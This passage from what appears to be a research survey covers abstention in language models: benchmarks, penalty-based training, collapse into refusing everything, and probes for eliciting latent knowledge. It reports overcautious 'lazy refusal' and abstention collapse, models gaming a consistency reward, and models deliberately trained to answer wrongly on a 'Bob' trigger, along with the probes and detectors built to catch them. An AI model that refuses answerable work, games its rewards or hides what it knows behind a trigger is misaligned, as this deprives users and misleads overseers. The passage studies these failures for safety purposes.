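The external threshold did clearly better at 50%, where the models were too cautious and withheld many answers worth giving. At 75%, the difference in score was too small to be sure of. The recalibration used labels from the test questions, which also favours the external threshold.

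A model can have its own consistent confidence threshold for answering, even if it does not follow the one in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o the option to abstain without stating a threshold, and the model became more likely to answer than to abstain at a calibrated confidence of about 77%. A fixed threshold of 77% would be far too low for a reporter that guards a diamond.

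### Benchmarks that count abstentions

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), measures whether models abstain on questions that have no answer. Mohamadi and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that training on problems with checkable answers makes models worse at abstaining. Such a test also needs answerable questions, because otherwise a model that always abstains would get a perfect score.

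AA-Omniscience, a knowledge benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model scores above zero only if more than half of the answers it gives are right. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that at least 33 of the slightly more than 36 frontier models on the benchmark scored below zero in 2025.

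GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, reached an accuracy of 57%, the highest on the benchmark at the time, according to the blog Live in the Future. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten instead of abstaining, so it answered roughly 38% of all questions wrongly and declined about 5%. Its score would be close to +19 points per 100 questions, but about 40% of the answers it gave were wrong.

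### Teaching a model to abstain

The most direct training method uses labelled examples. A builder finds the questions a model gets wrong, changes their targets to "I don't know", and trains the model on the full set. Moon tried a version of this with 2,276 TriviaQA questions and the model OLMo 3 7B. The prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%. The target was an answer if the model's recalibrated confidence was above the threshold, and "I don't know" otherwise.

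The trained model did not learn a general rule. It answered 31% of test questions at the 50% threshold. At a 30% threshold, which it had not seen in training, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly corrected this, and the model answered 64%, 27% and 5% of questions at thresholds of 30%, 50% and 75%. But both versions depended on the exact prompt. At a 75% threshold, the first version answered 1% of questions, but over 93% when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words.

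A builder can also add ⊥ to the model's vocabulary as a special token. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can output this token at any point in its reasoning, which ends the attempt and earns a fixed reward between 0 and 1. The best policy stops once the expected reward from continuing falls below that fixed reward. A reporter could use this policy to avoid finishing a long chain of reasoning that has already gone wrong.

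Most recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Mohamadi and colleagues use Chow's scores as the reward, with λ as the penalty for a wrong answer. For each value of λ, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. The last column shows what each copy would score per 100 problems with a 10-point penalty for each wrong answer.

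| λ in training | Coverage | Right, among answers | Score at a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 100% | 88.6% | −25 |
| 1 | 94% | 93.3% | 25 |
| 10 | 66% | 95.8% | 35 |

The third model gives up about 26 right answers per 100 problems to avoid about nine wrong ones. This much abstention is justified at a penalty of 10, because a model should then answer only if it is at least 91% sure, and only about three-quarters of the answers it gave up were right.

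Training one model to handle every penalty worked less well. When Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty λ during training and stated it in the prompt, the model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalty, compared with 34 points across the separately trained copies. A developer who knows how bad a false "yes" is would therefore do better to train a model for only the corresponding penalty.

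Other methods change the reward for abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of this reward controls the balance between accuracy and false answers. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies agents that search for information, for which refusing is much easier than searching. It calls the resulting drift towards refusal "lazy refusal" and gives a smaller reward for refusing questions the agent is more likely to answer correctly.

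*KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) has a model invent tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judge each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgments that agree with the majority, and abstention is not rewarded. After 30 rounds, agreement between Llama 3.1 8B's initial view of its tasks and its later judgments rose from 33.6% to 43.0%. On a separate set of 500 answerable and 500 unanswerable questions, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 56.1% to 63.1%. Qwen 2.5 7B improved by similar amounts.

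These gains required no human labels, which would suit questions about covert thefts. However, the reward measures consistency, so a model receives as much for giving the same wrong judgment eight times as for being right eight times. Kale and Dhami saw the models start to propose tasks whose wording made agreement easy, and had to filter these out.

### How penalties can silence correct answers

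Training with penalties can also lead a model to abstain on every question. Mohamadi and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With λ = 10, it abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles early in training, but later on only 10%. With λ = 20, it ended up abstaining on all the puzzles.

Che and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose half of a model's training questions are easy and it gets them right 90% of the time, while the other half are hard and it gets them right 20% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.5, answering gains 0.45 points on average for an easy question and loses 3.4 for a hard one. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions. But the model uses many of the same parameters for both decisions, so the larger losses on hard questions make it less likely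 to answer easy ones too.

Once a model rarely answers, training does little to make it answer more often. The probability of answering can be written as σ(*v*), where σ converts *v*, a number the model computes, to a probability. The effect of *v* on the expected score is proportional to σ(*v*)(1 − σ(*v*)). When the model answers once in 1,000 times, this factor is about 0.001, so training hardly changes *v*. Developers usually add a second term, the *KL penalty*, to keep a model close to its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that the penalty's effect on *v* contains the same factor, so it vanishes too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative number towards zero, which looks like progress on a training chart.

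They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with TriviaQA and PopQA questions, mixed so that answering every question loses points. They then measured the model on 500 separate questions that it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. The larger Qwen2.5-7B's probability of answering also collapsed. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but only to an average of 0.65.

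The puzzle results fit this account. A model that answers every puzzle gets about 16% wrong, so it roughly breaks even at a penalty of 5 and loses points at 10 and 20. The temporary collapse happened at 10 and the permanent one at 20.

A common training method can also change the effect of the penalty without the builder noticing. It samples a group of *G* replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one reply is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the answer's scaled reward is +√(*G* − 1) if it is right and −√(*G* − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Errors then count only as much as right answers, so the model learns to answer when it is more than 50% sure. It does this even when the penalty is 4.5, which should make it answer only when it is at least 82% sure.

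Che and colleagues therefore recommend training models to answer every question and report a confidence, and applying a threshold only afterwards. They score the confidence *c* with the Brier rule, 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under this rule alone, a model could improve its score by deliberately answering hard questions wrongly and reporting zero confidence. A model that is right with probability *q* and reports *c* = *q* scores 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) on average, which is 0.79 at *q* = 0.3 but 1 at *q* = 0. A separate reward of more than 1 point for each right answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly.

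With a reward of 2 points, the smaller model's coverage rose from 47% to about 80% during training, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. These results do not settle which method is better. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues compared their models with one trained to state its confidence in words, and their models scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty. Che and colleagues instead used a linear probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, and did not test stated confidence.

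### Whether the boundary carries over to new subjects

What a reporter learns about its own limits on simple plans must carry over to complicated ones. Mohamadi and colleagues found that learned limits carried over between two sets of medical questions. Models trained with higher penalties on one set made the same kind of trade-off between errors and coverage on the other.

Moon found that a threshold calibrated on one set of short factual questions can fail on another. With an external threshold of 75% calibrated on TriviaQA, models answered 29% of PopQA questions and scored worse than if they had always abstained. Thresholds calibrated on PopQA were too strict for TriviaQA, but they did not make models score worse than always abstaining. A builder who calibrates on easier cases, such as simple plans, may therefore end up with a model that is overconfident on harder ones.

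Moon also tested whether OLMo 3 had learned to recognize what it did not know or only which questions are generally hard. A copy trained on labels from a different model's successes and failures was about as good at choosing which questions to answer as a copy trained on OLMo 3's own, which suggests that the model had learned which questions are generally hard. Qwen2.5-7B's own labels did help it slightly, but Moon tested this with only one training run. The difference matters for a reporter because the predictor may represent a complicated plan clearly, and a reporter that had learned only general difficulty would still abstain on it.

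### Not knowing and declining to say

A model may output ⊥ because it has no good answer, or because its training or the wording of the prompt made it decline. A builder who knows the true answers can distinguish these cases by forcing the model to answer.

| Model | When it may abstain | When it has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA | Declines 63% of questions | About 9% of the extra answers are right |
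| OLMo 3 7B with the "I abstain" line, at a threshold of 50% | Declines 97% of questions | 32% of the answers to these are right |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B after training with penalties | Declines nearly all of 500 questions | 94% to 97% of the answers are right |

The first figure in the last column assumes that GPT-5-mini's other answers stayed the same. That model mostly declined questions it could not answer, whereas Qwen declined questions it could answer. OLMo 3 did some of both, since an average of 32% can include some questions that it answers reliably.

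How often a model abstains depends on how it is questioned as well as how it was trained. Qwen2.5-7B answered 91% of a set of questions it was able to answer, but only 51% when Che and colleagues gave it the option to abstain. In Mohamadi and colleagues' puzzles, a model trained with λ = 1 abstained on 19.5% of puzzles when asked once. When they asked again after each "I don't know", up to 64 times, the abstention rate fell to 0.5% and the share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. About four in five of the extra answers were right.

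An explanation from the model could help a user tell the cases apart. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to follow a refusal with a clarification when a question is unanswerable, for example because it leaves out a condition. But people could only check a reporter's explanation in scenes they already understood.

### Probes on models trained to give wrong answers

A probe that reads a model's internal states does not depend on what the model outputs. To test such probes, researchers need a model whose output is wrong while its internal state still contains the right answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues built such models by training language models on 12 data sets to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly otherwise.

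They trained linear probes on prompts without Bob and applied them to prompts with Bob. They measured results by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random true statement above a random false one. The models' own outputs had a much lower AUROC when Bob was present. The best probe recovered 89% of the difference, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data.

Abstaining when the model's output has low confidence would be a poor way to remove Bob's errors, because training rewarded the model for those answers. Abstaining when the internal state looks unusual is more promising, since an anomaly detector distinguished untruthful from truthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95. But if the detector's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 95% of the untruthful answers means abstaining on about 25% of the truthful ones, and catching 99% means abstaining on about half.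 The detector also needs examples of trustworthy behaviour to compare against. A planner that searched for thefts might still find some that look ordinary.

### Probes trained on easy or unlabelled data

The probes on quirky models were trained with correct labels. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, published by Anthropic, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that have no labels for the questions of interest. Some learn from labels on an easy task, such as comparing two numbers, and then judge harder statements. Others use no labels at all. One of these, CCS, appends "yes" and then "no" to each question and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions have opposite and confident values. The researchers tested the methods on two sizes of Llama 3.1 and three kinds of difficulty.

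The first difficulty is that a probe may find a feature other than truth. Canavan and colleagues took solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and added variations in punctuation, tense or flattery that were unrelated to whether the solution was right. Results got worse, and the most noticeable variations had the largest effect. On a set of political statements, most methods detected the speaker's political leaning instead of whether the statement was true, even though the prompt was clearly about truth.

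A confidence threshold offers little protection against a probe that detects political leaning instead of truth. Such a probe will be most confident about the most partisan statements, so it would still make errors on those even if it abstained on the rest. Combining many probes, which resembles keeping several hypotheses, avoided the political feature in one case but did not help reliably.

The second difficulty is that dangerous cases are rare. One data set contained safe and malicious sequences of computer commands, with safe sequences making up 50%, 99% or 100% of the training data. Methods without labels did poorly even with an equal split, partly because they picked up features such as text length, and they often did worse as malicious examples became rarer. The vault's owner may likewise have few or no examples of theft to train on.

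In the third test, Canavan and colleagues checked whether low confidence marks the questions on which a probe should abstain. They mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no agreed answer. A good probe would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and intermediate scores to the political claims. But many methods were at least as confident about the political claims as about the mathematics, so a confidence threshold would remove mathematics answers before political ones. One method, which repeatedly trained on its own earlier answers, ended up labeling all the politically liberal claims as correct.

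Part of this result comes from the artificial mixture, because some methods had learned to tell mathematics from politics. Narrow ELK also excludes questions without a definite answer, so a confident reply to them would not count as a failure. But an abstaining reporter needs a score that indicates whether a question has an answer that the model can supply, and the confidence of these probes did not indicate this. Combining easy labels with unlabelled data sometimes improved results, but no method did well on all three difficulties.

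Canavan and colleagues warn that a probe could learn the wrong feature without anyone noticing until it caused serious harm, because people would use these methods where they have no true labels, for example to catch an AI system breaking the law in ways nobody would notice. They recommend testing new methods on data sets that deliberately contain these difficulties and for which researchers know the answers.
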